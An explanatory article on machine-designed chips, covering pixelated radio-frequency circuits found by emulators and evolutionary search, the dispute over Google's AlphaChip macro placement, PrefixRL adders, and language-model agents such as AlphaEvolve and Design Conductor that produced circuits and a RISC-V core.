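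Simon Harding and Julian Miller later evolved a tone discriminator in the liquid crystal of a display panel. Researchers at the University of Twente applied voltages to a network of nanoparticles about 200 nanometres across and evolved the voltages until the network behaved as a chosen logic gate. RadioRadar's *Evolutionary approach to circuit design demonstrated* reports that one network could become any of 16 gates, and that the process took less than an hour and could work around defects in the material or even use them.

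These materials avoid one of the FPGA's problems, since nobody expects two clumps of nanoparticles to be identical. But each network would need its own settings, and an hour per gate is very slow when a factory can print billions of reliable transistors on a single chip. The approach makes more sense for materials whose physics nobody can yet model well enough to design circuits with them.

Most evolutionary hardware design is now done off the chip. *ECLIPSE* (2026), for example, is a software library that physicists, engineers and computer scientists built for evolving antennas and other space hardware. Like the designers of the ST5 antennas, they want to find shapes that engineers would overlook.

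## Why do radio chips designed by machine learning look random, and how well do they work?

Radio-frequency chips send and receive the signals of phones, Wi-Fi routers and car radars. The software that took over the detailed design of digital chips did much less for radio chips, because a radio chip's behaviour depends on the exact shape of its metal, as an antenna's does. In recent years several research groups have let software choose that shape one pixel at a time. The chips look nothing like those engineers draw, and some of them work very well.

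### Why radio design stayed a craft

In a digital chip, a wire only has to carry a voltage from one gate to the next, so software can put the gates almost anywhere as long as the signals arrive in time. This freedom disappears when a signal's wavelength shrinks towards the size of the chip. Radio waves travel through a chip's insulating layers at about half their speed in a vacuum, so a 1 GHz signal has a wavelength of about 15 cm and a 60 GHz signal about 2.5 mm. At 60 GHz, the voltage along a wire can go from its peak to zero in about 0.6 mm. The wire's length, width and bends then affect the signal, and so do the wires next to it.

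Engineers use shaped metal as circuit components. A spiral acts as an inductor, two interleaved spirals transfer power between circuits, and a strip of the right length changes the load that a transistor has to drive. Amplifiers need such structures because their transistors break down above a certain voltage, which limits the power they can deliver to a given load. If the voltage across a load R peaks at V, the power delivered is V²/2R. With a 2-volt limit, that is 40 milliwatts into the standard 50-ohm antenna, but 160 milliwatts into 12.5 ohms. Designers therefore put a metal structure between the transistors and the antenna that makes the antenna behave like a 12.5-ohm load. The structure has to do this at every frequency the amplifier uses while wasting little power as heat.

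Engineers describe such a structure by its scattering parameters, or S-parameters. S₂₁ is the wave that comes out of port 2 divided by the wave that went into port 1, and S₁₁ is the share reflected from port 1. If |S₂₁| is 0.9, 81% of the power gets through. Each parameter is a complex number, which represents the timing of the wave as well as its strength, and its value varies with frequency.

No simple formula gives the S-parameters of an arbitrary piece of metal, so a computer has to solve Maxwell's equations, the basic laws of electricity and magnetism, for the whole structure. Designers usually pick a familiar shape, simulate it, adjust it and simulate it again. This can take a skilled team months, according to Gruet's University of Southern California (USC) article *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before* (2026). The abstract of the IMS conference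 talk *AI-Enabled End-to-End RF and RFIC Design* (2026) describes the field as dominated by "thumb rules and trial and error techniques".

### From light to radio

Designers of chips that guide light had already tried another approach, inverse design, in which the user specifies the wanted behaviour and the computer works out a structure that produces it. According to *Advancing statistical learning and artificial intelligence in nanophotonics inverse design*, early programs ran a separate optimization for each device and usually kept no knowledge from one search to use in the next. A neural network can keep some of it. The review *Free-form optimization of nanophotonic devices* describes how Tahersima and colleagues designed a square component that splits a beam of light. They divided the square into 20 by 20 points, each either etched or left alone, and trained a network to predict from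 those 400 values how much light would reach each output. They also trained a network to work backwards from the light to the pattern.

Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton University used a similar approach for radio chips. Its 2023 paper *Deep-Learning-Based Inverse-Designed Millimeter-Wave Passives and Power Amplifiers* presents the method and a working amplifier. The group became widely known after Emir Ali Karahan, Sengupta and colleagues at Princeton and the Indian Institute of Technology Madras published a broader version in Nature Communications in December 2024. The designs included antennas, filters and power splitters, according to *Generated Chip Designs Work in Mysterious Ways*, an account from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

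The method treats the metal as a grid of pixels, each filled or empty. A neural network learns to predict the S-parameters of any pattern on the grid, and an evolutionary algorithm uses those predictions to search for a pattern with the desired S-parameters. The network is an emulator, a trained model that predicts a simulation's result much faster than the simulation runs.

### Training an emulator

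In *Deep Learning-Driven Black-Box Doherty Power Amplifier With Pixelated Output Combiner*, Zhou, Chang and Widén (2026) used the same approach on a larger scale, on a circuit board instead of a chip. They designed a piece of metal about 27 mm square that combines the outputs of two amplifiers. Its grid of 15 by 15 pixels allows 2²²⁵ patterns, or about 5 × 10⁶⁷.

To train the emulator, the researchers used a script that generated 77,000 random patterns, with about half the pixels filled on average. The script checked that metal connected the ports, then simulated each pattern. Each simulation took about 24 seconds and four ran at once, so the whole set took about 129 hours. Rotating or mirroring a pattern mostly changes which port is which, so the researchers could make eight training examples from each simulation.

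The emulator was a convolutional neural network, a type common in image recognition. It slides small grids of weights across the picture to detect local patterns, which suits this problem because neighbouring pixels affect each other's currents. Training adjusted the weights to reduce the average difference between the predicted and simulated S-parameters.

Emulators make very large searches practical. *Alpha-RF* (2026) reports an emulator for filters that takes under 100 milliseconds per prediction, compared with 4 minutes for a full simulation. At those speeds, scoring 100,000 candidates would take less than 3 hours with the emulator and 278 days with full simulations. The simulations used to train the emulator take additional time, but they are needed only once for each kind of structure.

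The search also needs a target that suits the transistors. Zhou and colleagues calculated it from data on how their transistors performed with different loads, and a genetic algorithm then looked for a pattern with the required S-parameters. They built two amplifiers this way. Each delivered about 26 watts at 2.75 GHz, with a maximum efficiency above 74% that was still above 52% at an eighth of full power. An ideal class B amplifier, a common type, would drop from 79% to 28% over the same range.

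### Flipping pixels without an emulator

Vinay Chenna and his supervisor Hossein Hashemi at USC use neither the emulator nor any machine learning. In *Algorithmic Design and Optimization of On-Chip Multilayered Pixelated Passive Networks*, they note that earlier pixel designs used only one layer of metal, although chips have many. They used three metal layers, plus two layers of vias, the small vertical connectors between them.

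Each position on the grid can have up to three layers of metal, and a via can join two neighbouring layers only if both are present. That leaves 13 ways to fill a position. If all three layers are present, there are four ways, because each of the two vias can be there or not. If only two neighbouring layers are present, there are two possible pairs, each with or without a via, which gives four more. The other five arrangements of metal allow no via, so each adds one. One design had 11 rows and 15 columns, but its left and right halves mirrored each other, so the program had to fill only 88 positions. That still allows 13⁸⁸ designs, or about 10⁹⁸.

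Simulating several layers took 10 to 20 times as long as simulating one. Chenna told Gruet that generating enough training data for an emulator would take several decades. Simulations in the USC runs averaged about 80 seconds, so 77,000 of them, the number Zhou and colleagues used, would take about ten weeks. Chenna's estimate presumably assumes a far larger training set, which seems reasonable for a much larger design space.

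The USC program starts from a simple piece of metal joining all the ports. In each round it makes six copies of the current design, flips up to nine random pixels in each, and simulates all six. The best of the six replaces the current design if it scores higher. For a power combiner, which merges the outputs of two amplifiers, the score was the lowest value of |S₂₁| between 20 and 120 GHz. A design that reached 0.65 at most frequencies but 0.4 at its worst would score 0.4, so the score rises only when the weakest frequency improves. Designing each combiner took 250 to 500 simulations, or 6 to 10 hours.

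The method of keeping only improvements got stuck in IBM's chip-placement experiments. Flipping several pixels at once helps somewhat. For some filters, Chenna and Hashemi also began with a particle swarm, in which each design in a small group varies separately while moving towards the best ones found so far. They write that they did not have the resources for enough runs to measure how often either method succeeds.

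The USC program can also design whole amplifiers. *Inverse Design of Multilayered Pixelated mm-Wave Power Amplifiers* reports that it produced complete layouts of an amplifier's core, including the transistors, in a few days. In *MIM Capacitor-Assisted Inverse Design of Nonintuitive Amplifiers*, a similar algorithm also chooses the number, size and position of added capacitors.

### How well the chips work

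The two most important figures for a power amplifier are its maximum output power and its power-added efficiency, which is the radio power it adds to the signal divided by the power it draws from its supply.

The USC group's *Topology-Optimized Nonintuitive Multilayered mm-Wave Power Amplifiers* gives measurements for an amplifier in the W-band, the frequencies from 75 to 110 GHz. For comparison, *45–100-GHz UWB and W-Band High-Efficiency SiGe Power Amplifiers*, from 2025, describes two amplifiers that engineers designed in a more conventional way. All four are silicon-germanium chips:

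| Amplifier | Frequencies | Maximum output | Power-added efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Princeton, pixelated | 30–94 GHz | 47–89 milliwatts | 16–24.7% |
| Conventional, wide band | 45–100 GHz | 100 milliwatts | 17.3% at peak |
| USC, pixelated | W-band | over 54 milliwatts | over 30% at peak |
| Conventional, W-band | W-band | 102 milliwatts | 22.4% at peak |

Both pixelated amplifiers have higher peak efficiency than their conventional counterparts, and the Princeton one covers a wider band relative to its frequency. The conventional ones deliver more power, nearly twice as much in the W-band. Differences between the factories' processes could explain part of either gap. According to Boing Boing's *AI-designed radio chips look like QR codes and beat human ones*, Sengupta reports in a 2026 IEEE Spectrum article that his group's prototypes beat the best silicon circuits on bandwidth, power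 and efficiency. The table supports this for bandwidth and efficiency. The wide-band conventional amplifier delivers slightly more power than Princeton's, but it came out two years later.

The evidence for other components is more mixed. Chenna and Hashemi's power combiners beat earlier ones on loss, bandwidth and area, but only in simulation. They manufactured and measured their filters, which performed about as well as many published designs but not as well as some of the best conventional ones. This is a weak test of the method because they had not tuned the filters for peak performance. Their program also saved space in an unusual way, by shrinking every pixel slightly, running the search until performance recovered, and repeating this for about three days. One filter's pixels went from 10 to 6.5 micrometres wide, which cut the area of the pattern by more than half with no loss of performance.

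Estimates of design time depend on what they include. DeepLearning.AI reports that the Princeton method designs chips in minutes, but that presumably means starting with a trained emulator, and Zhou and colleagues needed more than five days of simulation before training theirs. Hashemi's group expects to cut a design cycle of six to twelve months to between a few days and two weeks. These are developers' own estimates, and I trust the measured running times more than the comparison with human teams.

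### Can anyone understand the shapes?

Live Science quotes Sengupta as saying that the structures "look randomly shaped" and that "Humans cannot really understand them." Hashemi, who has designed radio chips for nearly 30 years, told Gruet he could not explain why his student's designs were better than his own.

The physics of the pixelated structures is understood. They are designed using a simulator, and Chenna and Hashemi report that their manufactured structures closely matched the simulations. An engineer can calculate the current in any pixel, or delete that pixel and calculate what changes. Thompson's tone circuit, by contrast, relied on some effect in the silicon that he could not identify, and it failed when he simulated it.

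The shapes come with no explanation of what each part does. In a spiral inductor, each extra turn adds inductance, so an engineer who needs a lower frequency knows to add one. A pixelated pattern has no such rule, so a new specification usually requires a new search.

Much of the random look comes from how the search works. The score does not reward tidiness, and many different patterns have nearly the same S-parameters. Chenna and Hashemi ran the same search twice from the same starting layout and got two different filters with almost identical measured loss and bandwidth. The program also accepts or rejects up to nine flips together, so a useless flip can be kept because it was tested with a useful one.

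A fine enough grid of pixels can approximate any conventional shape, so the best pattern on it should be about as good as the best conventional design, or better. But this doesn't explain what makes a particular pattern good.

Some automated designs look ordinary. Saha, Newell and colleagues (2026), in *K-TRAIL*, trained a program on about 90,000 layouts of six familiar types, such as spirals and winding lines. Given the S-parameters of a winding line, the program once produced a spiral that behaved almost the same. In three simulated amplifier designs, it met or came close to its targets using familiar shapes, but those targets covered only 39.5 to 40.5 GHz. The Princeton amplifier's much wider range may be harder to reach with such shapes. *COmPOSER* (2026) also uses standard inductors and transmission lines, so that designers can understand the result. It chooses their dimensions with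 machine learning, more than 1,000 times faster than by simulation.

Chenna and Hashemi see a use for patterns that are hard to understand. A company could give each customer a chip with a different pattern and trace a leaked design to its source. A thief who didn't understand the pattern would also struggle to disguise a copy.

### Designs that fail

A search through many thousands of candidates tends to favor designs whose performance the emulator overestimates, so some of the top scorers will be worse than predicted. Pixelated metal makes this problem worse because tiny changes to the layout can have large effects. Saha and colleagues show a layout in which adding a single pixel substantially changes S₂₁. A network trained on other patterns may not predict such a jump.

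Programs that generate layouts directly can also fail badly. Saha and colleagues used a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a layout appears. On its own, the model sometimes produced plausible-looking layouts with breaks in the metal. The errors in their S-parameters were around 100% or more of the size of the correct response, where 100% is the error for a structure that neither transmits nor reflects anything.

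To reduce these errors, Saha and colleagues put the simulator back into the process. The program generates 64 layouts in parallel and simulates them at several points during generation. Each time, it estimates which changes in the metal go with S-parameters closer to the target and shifts all 64 layouts in that direction. This reduced the errors substantially, but each correction takes 64 simulations. The researchers still simulate the final layouts before choosing one, and they have not yet tested the method on manufactured chips.

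Two pixels that touch only at a corner break manufacturing rules and can stop a simulation from reaching an answer, so Chenna and Hashemi's program extends one pixel to overlap the other slightly. They expect ordinary manufacturing errors to matter little, because their pixels are several micrometres wide and the errors are tens of nanometres. But their search did not allow for variation in layer thickness, and they write that a proper statistical test would require thousands of chips or simulation software they did not have.

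People still set the targets, choose the grid and check the results. *AI-driven designs reshape the future of wireless chip technology* reports Sengupta's view that designers are needed to correct the software's errors, and that the aim is to make them more productive instead of replacing them. Hashemi expects far fewer designers to eventually do the same work. Companies are now automating more of the steps around the search. *RFChipAgent* (Khodkumbhe, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the chip company Qualcomm in which AI agents propose circuits for a 60 GHz receiver amplifier, run the simulator and adjust the designs, under human supervision.

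## Does machine learning lay out chips better than experts and older software?

The radio programs took over work that older design software had left to people, and digital chip design had similar work. Software had placed standard cells since the 1980s, but engineers still spent months deciding where to put the large memories among them. In 2021 researchers at Google reported that a program trained by reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trying things and receiving a score, placed the memories at least as well as Google's own engineers. Other researchers have disputed the result ever since.

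### Placing memories one at a time

Engineers divide a large chip into dozens of blocks. Each block contains millions of tiny standard cells and up to a few hundred macros, which are much larger components, mostly memories. Floorplanning means deciding where to put the cells and macros. Macros are harder to place because placement software can treat a cell as a point but not a macro. Engineers choose positions for the macros, wait up to 72 hours for their software to evaluate the layout, and try again.

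In *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021) treated macro placement as a game, using a method Google later named AlphaChip. The program starts with an empty grid, typically about 30 by 30 squares, and places one macro per turn, the largest first. At each turn, it has information called the state, which includes the sizes of the components, the connections between them, the macros already in place and the macro to place next. An action is the choice of a square for that macro. The program rules out squares where components would fill more than 60% of the space. A neural network gives each remaining square a probability, and the program draws a square at random using those probabilities.

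After the last macro, a quick routine places the standard cells, grouped into a few thousand clusters, by treating their connections as springs. Only then does the program receive a reward:

reward = −(W + λ·C + γ·D)

W is the wire length, estimated as in TimberWolf. C is congestion, the share of the wiring space in use, averaged over the most crowded tenth of the grid. D is density, or how tightly the components are packed, and λ and γ set how much C and D count. Training makes the choices that led to high rewards more likely. Training takes tens of thousands of layouts, so the reward has to be a quick estimate, which leaves out timing and power.

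Simulated annealing can use the same score, but it starts from scratch on every chip. Mirhoseini and colleagues wanted a program that improved with practice. Their network calculates 32 numbers to describe each component, based on its features and connections, so it can work on any block. They pre-trained it for 48 hours on 20 blocks from Google's AI chips, called Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), then fine-tuned it on each new block for up to six hours.

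### Results on Google's own chips

The main test used five TPU blocks that AlphaChip had not been trained on. On all five, the latest signal missed its deadline by less in AlphaChip's layout than in the one by Google's engineers. AlphaChip's layouts needed less wire on three blocks and 0.3% more on the other two. RePlAce, an academic program that spreads components apart as if they were electric charges, ran in under an hour, but three of its five layouts were too slow or too congested to use.

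Mirhoseini and colleagues also ran 80 annealing searches for 18 hours with different settings. The best results averaged 14.4% more wire and 24.1% more congestion than AlphaChip's.

One AlphaChip layout put the macros in a ring around the standard cells, which reduced the total wire length. Because the TPU blocks are confidential, the paper shows this layout only as a blurred image beside an engineer's layout, and nobody outside Google could repeat the main test.

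### The first outside tests

A second team at Google found that annealing beat the learned method when given more kinds of moves and better starting layouts. Google declined to publish the work in 2022, after an internal committee concluded that the experiments did not support the claims. At the University of California, San Diego, Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) rebuilt parts of the method that Google had not released and tested it on public chip designs. Annealing, human experts and a commercial placement program from Cadence all did better than the learned method.

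In *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*, Markov (2024) drew on two earlier studies to argue that the Nature paper's integrity was "substantially undermined". He pointed out that the six-hour figure excluded pre-training and that the paper didn't report how much effort the human designers had made. He also objected that Google had grouped the standard cells using starting positions from commercial software without disclosing this in the paper.

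The objection about starting positions is now much weaker. The San Diego group's first study found that they reduced wire length by up to 10%. When the group repeated the experiment with newer code and longer training, the layouts were about as good without the starting positions.

In September 2023, Nature added a note to the Google researchers' paper that it was investigating the performance claims. In April 2024, one of the journal's editors told the researchers that there was "little that actually needs correcting". Nature removed the note that September and published an addendum by the researchers. Markov replied that the addendum addressed none of the main concerns. He also repeated fraud allegations from a lawsuit by a researcher whom Google had dismissed. The Google researchers deny the allegations and cite a Google investigator's statement that the dismissed researcher had admitted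 to having no evidence.

Almost everyone in the dispute has a stake in it. The method's defenders invented it, and Kahng helped write RePlAce. According to Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, Markov worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software, and did not disclose in his critique that he had co-authored the unpublished Google study.

Their reply also criticized the 2023 tests. The San Diego group hadn't pre-trained the network, which Goldie and colleagues compared to judging the Go program AlphaGo by a version that had never seen a game. The group had used 26 processes to generate practice layouts instead of 512, and 8 graphics processors instead of 16. It had stopped training while the network was still improving, and had tested it on chips designed for older 45 and 12 nanometre manufacturing processes, while Google worked at 7 nanometres and below.

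The group skipped pre-training because Google had not released a pre-trained network and had stated in its instructions that training from scratch gave results as good as those in the paper.

### Testing again with Google's network

In September 2024 Google announced the release of a pre-trained network. The San Diego researchers used it in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, a study that a journal accepted in December 2025. They raised the number of practice processes to 256, doubled the length of training and added 7-nanometre designs. They kept 8 graphics processors because Google's researchers had recommended that setup.

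They also strengthened the annealing program they compared with machine learning. It runs 80 searches at once. Nine times during the run, it keeps the best eight and replaces the others with copies of them.

The results for BlackParrot, a four-core processor with 220 macros, in a 7-nanometre process were:

| Method | Wire length | Total lateness of signals | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, pre-trained by Google | 8.88 m | 1,449 ns | 58 hours |
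| Simulated annealing | 7.27 m | 425 ns | 10 hours |
| RePlAce | 6.72 m | 590 ns | 12 minutes |
| Cadence's program | 6.10 m | 240 ns | 39 minutes |
| Human expert | 6.52 m | 357 ns | under 12 hours |

AlphaChip used 8 graphics processors and 576 processor threads, while annealing used 80 threads. Commercial software finished every layout after the macros were in place, so the differences come mainly from where the macros were placed.

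Across nine cases (three chip designs, each in three manufacturing processes), simulated annealing used less wire than AlphaChip in seven, but AlphaChip had less total signal lateness in more than half of the nine. Cadence's program used the least wire in eight. Human experts did better than AlphaChip in five of the six cases involving the two larger designs. AlphaChip did worst on the BlackParrot design.

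Google was right that pre-training matters. AlphaChip's layout of BlackParrot needed 11.38 metres of wire when the network was trained from scratch and 22% less with Google's pre-trained network, but this reduction did not change the ranking.

The San Diego group also seems to have run the method properly. Its AlphaChip layout for Ariane, a small open-source processor, scored slightly better than the one Google had published. Annealing scored better still, with 14% less estimated wire.

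AlphaChip also did worse than simulated annealing on a larger design. Google's addendum said that engineers had used AlphaChip on blocks with more than 500 macros, so Cheng and colleagues joined four copies of Ariane to make a design with 532. Annealing took 10 hours on it, compared with 189 for AlphaChip, and needed 12% less wire.

Goldie and colleagues had called it unfair to compare a 2020 method with commercial software released years later. Cheng and colleagues therefore tested three versions of Cadence's program, including some released before the Nature paper, on a 7-nanometre design of the Ariane processor. All three produced layouts with 13% to 17% less wire than AlphaChip's, although signals in AlphaChip's layout missed their timing deadlines by less in total.

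The study tested the method as published in 2021. It left out a newer routine that Google now recommends for placing the standard cells, so a current version of AlphaChip might do better.

### A score that misses what matters

In the BlackParrot test, the human expert's layout had less wire and less lateness than AlphaChip's, but a worse score. The score adds wire length to half the congestion and half the density:

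AlphaChip: 0.067 + 0.5 × 0.833 + 0.5 × 0.848 = 0.908
Human expert: 0.057 + 0.5 × 1.053 + 0.5 × 1.204 = 1.186

A lower score is better. Wire length makes up only 7% of AlphaChip's total score, so the human layout scores worse almost entirely because it is more crowded. But the routing software could wire both layouts about equally cleanly, so the score penalized the expert for crowding that didn't make the wiring noticeably worse.

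Cheng and colleagues also compared the scores of 30 AlphaChip layouts for Ariane with the layouts' final measurements. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.40 for wire length, 0.09 for total lateness and 0.05 for the lateness of the latest signal.

Goldie and colleagues answered an earlier version of this analysis by saying that machine learning often uses scores only loosely related to the real goal. They also objected that the analysis had left out poorly scoring layouts. Leaving them out probably does lower the correlation, but the final stages of a search involve choosing among good layouts, where the score seems least informative.

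Annealing used the same flawed score, so a bad score doesn't explain why AlphaChip lost to it. A better one could improve both methods.

### Evidence from inside Google

Google's best evidence comes from an internal comparison that Goldie and colleagues say software licences prevented them from publishing. In May 2020, Google engineers ranked anonymous layouts of 20 TPU blocks, and a panel of seven experts reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip's layouts beat those of one commercial program on 13 blocks, lost on 4 and tied on 3. Against another program, they won on 15, lost on 1 and tied on 4. AlphaChip also produced the best layout more often than the human experts did.

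Google has used AlphaChip's layouts in real products. Goldie and colleagues list 10 in the TPU v5e, 15 in the v5p, 25 in Trillium, the sixth generation, and 7 in Google's Axion processor. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* (September 2024) says that the chip company MediaTek has extended the method. The TPU counts end with Trillium, two generations before the TPUs that Vahdat (2026) describes in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*.

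Markov suggests that Google may have used its own method out of loyalty, on blocks that don't affect a chip's speed. Goldie and colleagues call this absurd, because the TPU is a multibillion-dollar project and its engineers took a long time to trust the layouts. Google's growing use of AlphaChip makes Markov's explanation less likely. It shows that AlphaChip's layouts were good enough for demanding chips, but not that the San Diego group's annealing program would have done worse on the same blocks.

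Google's blocks may also suit AlphaChip better than public designs do. Successive TPUs probably contain similar blocks, and Markov notes that a follow-up study by Google researchers found pre-training improved layout quality only when it used earlier versions of the same design. That would make AlphaChip useful to a company that revises its chips every year, even if it isn't the best choice for a new design. Outsiders can't test this without the TPU designs.

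Markov cites a 2024 Chinese study that compared seven placement methods on 20 circuits and found that the machine-learning methods did worse than RePlAce and similar programs. The title of *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) suggests that expert-level results are still a goal for the field.

### Adders that a learner edits

NVIDIA researchers used reinforcement learning on a much smaller problem, the arrangement of logic inside an adder. When a computer adds two binary numbers, each column generates a carry if both bits are 1, blocks one if both are 0, and passes one along if the bits differ. Two neighbouring groups of columns together behave like the left group, unless the left group passes carries along, in which case they behave like the right group.

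The adder needs the combined result for columns 0 to 1, 0 to 2, and so on up to the last column. For four columns, it can work from right to left, using three combinations that each wait for the one before. Or it can combine columns 0 and 1 at the same time as columns 2 and 3, then combine the first result with column 2 and, in the same step, with the second result. That takes four combinations but only two steps, so the adder is larger and faster.

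Engineers have several regular patterns for wider adders, such as those published by Jack Sklansky in 1960 and by Peter Kogge and Harold Stone in 1973. In *PrefixRL*, Roy, Raiman and colleagues (2022) let a program depart from these patterns. The program represents an adder as a graph in which each node is one combination and the links show which results feed into it. At each step it adds or deletes a node, and a repair routine restores any missing node that others depend on. A 32-bit adder has 465 optional nodes, so there are at most 2^465, or about 10^140, designs. Every repaired graph adds correctly because the combining rule gives the same answer however the columns are grouped.

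Roy and colleagues ran synthesis software on every new adder instead of using a quick estimate, and rewarded reductions in area and delay. Synthesizing each 64-bit adder took about 36 seconds, so they spread the work over 192 processes and trained for about five days. They trained separate programs with 15 different balances between area and delay to get adders ranging from small to fast.

At the same delay, the best new 64-bit adders took up to 30.2% less area than the best earlier designs, and the best new 32-bit adders up to 16.0% less. These maximum savings came at very short delays. The 32-bit adders saved 2% to 8% over much of the range of delays, and the 64-bit adders saved 12% to 20% in the middle of it. The new adders lack the repeating structure of Sklansky's or Kogge and Stone's, because nothing in the reward favored regularity.

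The researchers also trained programs on a simple formula that counted each node as one unit of area and estimated delay from the number of nodes each one feeds. By that formula, their adders needed 11.7% less area at the shortest delay than designs found by annealing in 2018. After synthesis, both sets did worse than some older designs, including Sklansky's. The formula had the same weakness as AlphaChip's score, but here the researchers could replace it with the real measurement. The comparison used only published annealing designs, so a stronger annealing program might have narrowed the gap, as it did with macros.

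PrefixRL's main tests used open-source software and a public cell library, so other researchers can repeat them. Roy and colleagues also tested seven of its adders with a commercial synthesis program and an 8-nanometre industrial process, neither of which was used in training. The adders were smaller and faster than the program's built-in ones at every delay target except the shortest. That comparison depends on proprietary software and cells, and it covers only the adders, not a finished chip.

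## How much of a chip can AI agents now design?

PrefixRL could only rearrange adders. Large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and code, can write Verilog for any kind of circuit, and companies have built them into agents for chip design. An agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly takes an action, such as editing a file or running a simulator, and uses the result to choose the next one.

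By late 2026, agents could turn a page of requirements into the complete layout of a simple processor core, and language models had helped to improve arithmetic circuits inside commercial AI chips. The agents produce layouts by running the older software for synthesis, placement, routing and simulation. No company appears to have sold a chip that an agent designed by itself.

### Evolving Verilog with a language model

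Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes an evolutionary search in which a language model makes the changes. The system gives the model a prompt that includes programs from earlier rounds, and the model proposes new versions. Evaluator programs run and score each version, and a database stores the results. An evolutionary algorithm then picks stored programs for the next prompts. Google uses two of its Gemini models, a fast one to try many ideas and a more powerful one to make better suggestions.

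Every string of bits was a valid circuit on Thompson's chip, but random changes to Verilog would mostly produce code that synthesis programs reject. A language model's changes are more often valid, so the search wastes fewer tests. The search still needs an evaluator that can score the results automatically, as Koza's runs did.

In 2025 AlphaEvolve rewrote the Verilog of an arithmetic circuit that Google's TPUs use to multiply matrices, removing unneeded bits. Google's announcement doesn't show the circuit, but here is a simple example. Suppose a circuit multiplies pairs of 4-bit numbers and adds up 16 of the products. The largest product is 15 × 15 = 225, so the largest total is 3,600, which fits in 12 bits. If the Verilog sets aside 16 bits for the total, the top four are always 0, and an engineer can delete them. Synthesis software also removes some logic that can't affect a result, so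 it might have made part of such a saving anyway. Google required the new circuit to pass verification before adding it to a forthcoming TPU.

A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a regular tool in TPU design. It quotes Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, calling one proposed circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that it went straight into the silicon of the next TPUs. The announcement doesn't describe the circuit, what made it counterintuitive, or how much it saved. Dean might have meant the 2025 circuit, although removing unneeded bits doesn't sound very counterintuitive. If the proposal was in Verilog, as in 2025, Google's engineers could at least read it line by line.

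### A processor core from 219 words

Verkor, a startup, gave its agent system the much larger job of designing a processor core. *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) reports that the system produced the core, VerCore, in 12 hours from a 219-word document. VerCore runs RISC-V, a published set of processor instructions that any company can use for free.

The document had already settled much of the design. It specified a five-stage pipeline, a standard arrangement in which up to five instructions are in progress at once, each at a different step. It also set a target speed of 1.6 GHz and allowed an average of at most 1.5 clock cycles per instruction. Verkor supplied the instruction manuals, a compiler and Spike, a program that simulates a correct RISC-V processor. The system also had a store of design knowledge. Verkor keeps the details of how its software works secret.

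Design Conductor first wrote and reviewed a design proposal, then wrote the Verilog and a test for each module. Next it ran small programs on a simulation of the whole core and compared every result with Spike's. In one test, the core stored its third value in register 5 instead of register 2. The system traced the error to a jump instruction. A pipeline fetches the next instruction before it knows whether the current one will jump elsewhere. If the jump happens, the pipeline has to discard the fetched instruction, but VerCore was executing it.

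The system then used open-source software called OpenROAD to lay out the core, read the timing reports, and changed the Verilog where signals were too slow. It also had to choose how early in the pipeline to decide on jumps. An early decision wastes one clock tick per jump and a later one wastes two, but deciding early puts more logic into one stage, which can slow the clock. If one instruction in five jumps and everything else runs perfectly, the average is 1.2 ticks per instruction with the early decision and 1.4 with the late one, so the late version needs a clock 17% faster to keep up. Design Conductor laid out versions of both kinds and found that the early decision worked better.

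VerCore reached 1.48 GHz, 7.5% below the target, when Verkor stopped the run. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI agent designs a complete RISC-V CPU from a 219-word spec sheet*, the work took many tens of billions of tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. On CoreMark, a small standard test of processor speed, the core scored 3,261, about the same as an Intel Celeron laptop processor from 2011. But the Celeron was a finished product, while VerCore's layout leaves out the caches, the fast memories that supply a processor with data. The paper's title describes the core as "Linux-capable", but the tests in the paper are small programs such as CoreMark.

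Nobody seems to have manufactured VerCore. The news site daily.dev reports that Verkor had checked it only in simulation and planned to show it running on an FPGA at the 2026 Design Automation Conference. The layout uses ASAP7, a realistic but fictional 7-nanometre process that universities use for research, so someone would have to lay out the core again before a real factory could make it.

Krishna and colleagues believe this was the first time an autonomous agent had taken a processor from specification to layout. *Pushing the Limits of Machine Design* (2023) describes an earlier learning program that generated a RISC-V processor in under five hours from examples of correct inputs and outputs. The processor could run Linux at about the speed of Intel's 80486SX, an early-1990s chip. The researchers estimated that people took about 5,000 hours to design an equivalent processor.

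Verkor's system may not have been essential either. In *From Natural Language to a 1.55 GHz Verified GDS on ASAP7*, Hsu describes doing similar work alone with a language-model agent, one workstation and a consumer subscription. The resulting core was slightly faster than VerCore, at 1.55 GHz on the same invented process, but it was also simpler, because the basic RISC-V instruction set Hsu used has no multiplication. The result still suggests that much of the design ability comes from the general-purpose models.

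The Verkor paper describes several mistakes made during the design process. The models sometimes treated Verilog as an ordinary program that runs one line after another, although all parts of a circuit work at the same time. One model assumed that fewer lines of code would make a signal's path shorter. When a design was too slow, the system first tried a major change to the pipeline instead of looking for a simple cause. The timing reports eventually revealed these errors, but they took extra time and tokens.

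The system also needed very precise requirements. Without the limit on ticks per instruction, it sometimes produced a core that handled jumps much less efficiently. An evolutionary search has the same weakness when its fitness function omits a requirement. Krishna and colleagues conclude that experienced architects, the engineers who decide a processor's overall structure, still need to guide such systems.

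### A design with no public model

Some engineers objected that the language models had probably seen public RISC-V cores during training. The objection is reasonable, since a five-stage pipeline is one of the most widely taught designs in computing, though Verkor's founders call it "specious". The company's second paper, *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026), gives a better answer by describing four new designs, including an accelerator called VerTQ that took 80 hours.

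VerTQ runs TurboQuant, a Google method for compressing the working memory that a language model keeps about the text it is processing. The AI system that designed it received about a page of instructions, the TurboQuant paper and an existing software version. Krishna and colleagues know of no earlier hardware for TurboQuant, so the system probably had no finished design to copy. The largest version has 5,129 arithmetic units, and its layout on a large FPGA runs at 125 MHz, the speed Verkor asked for.

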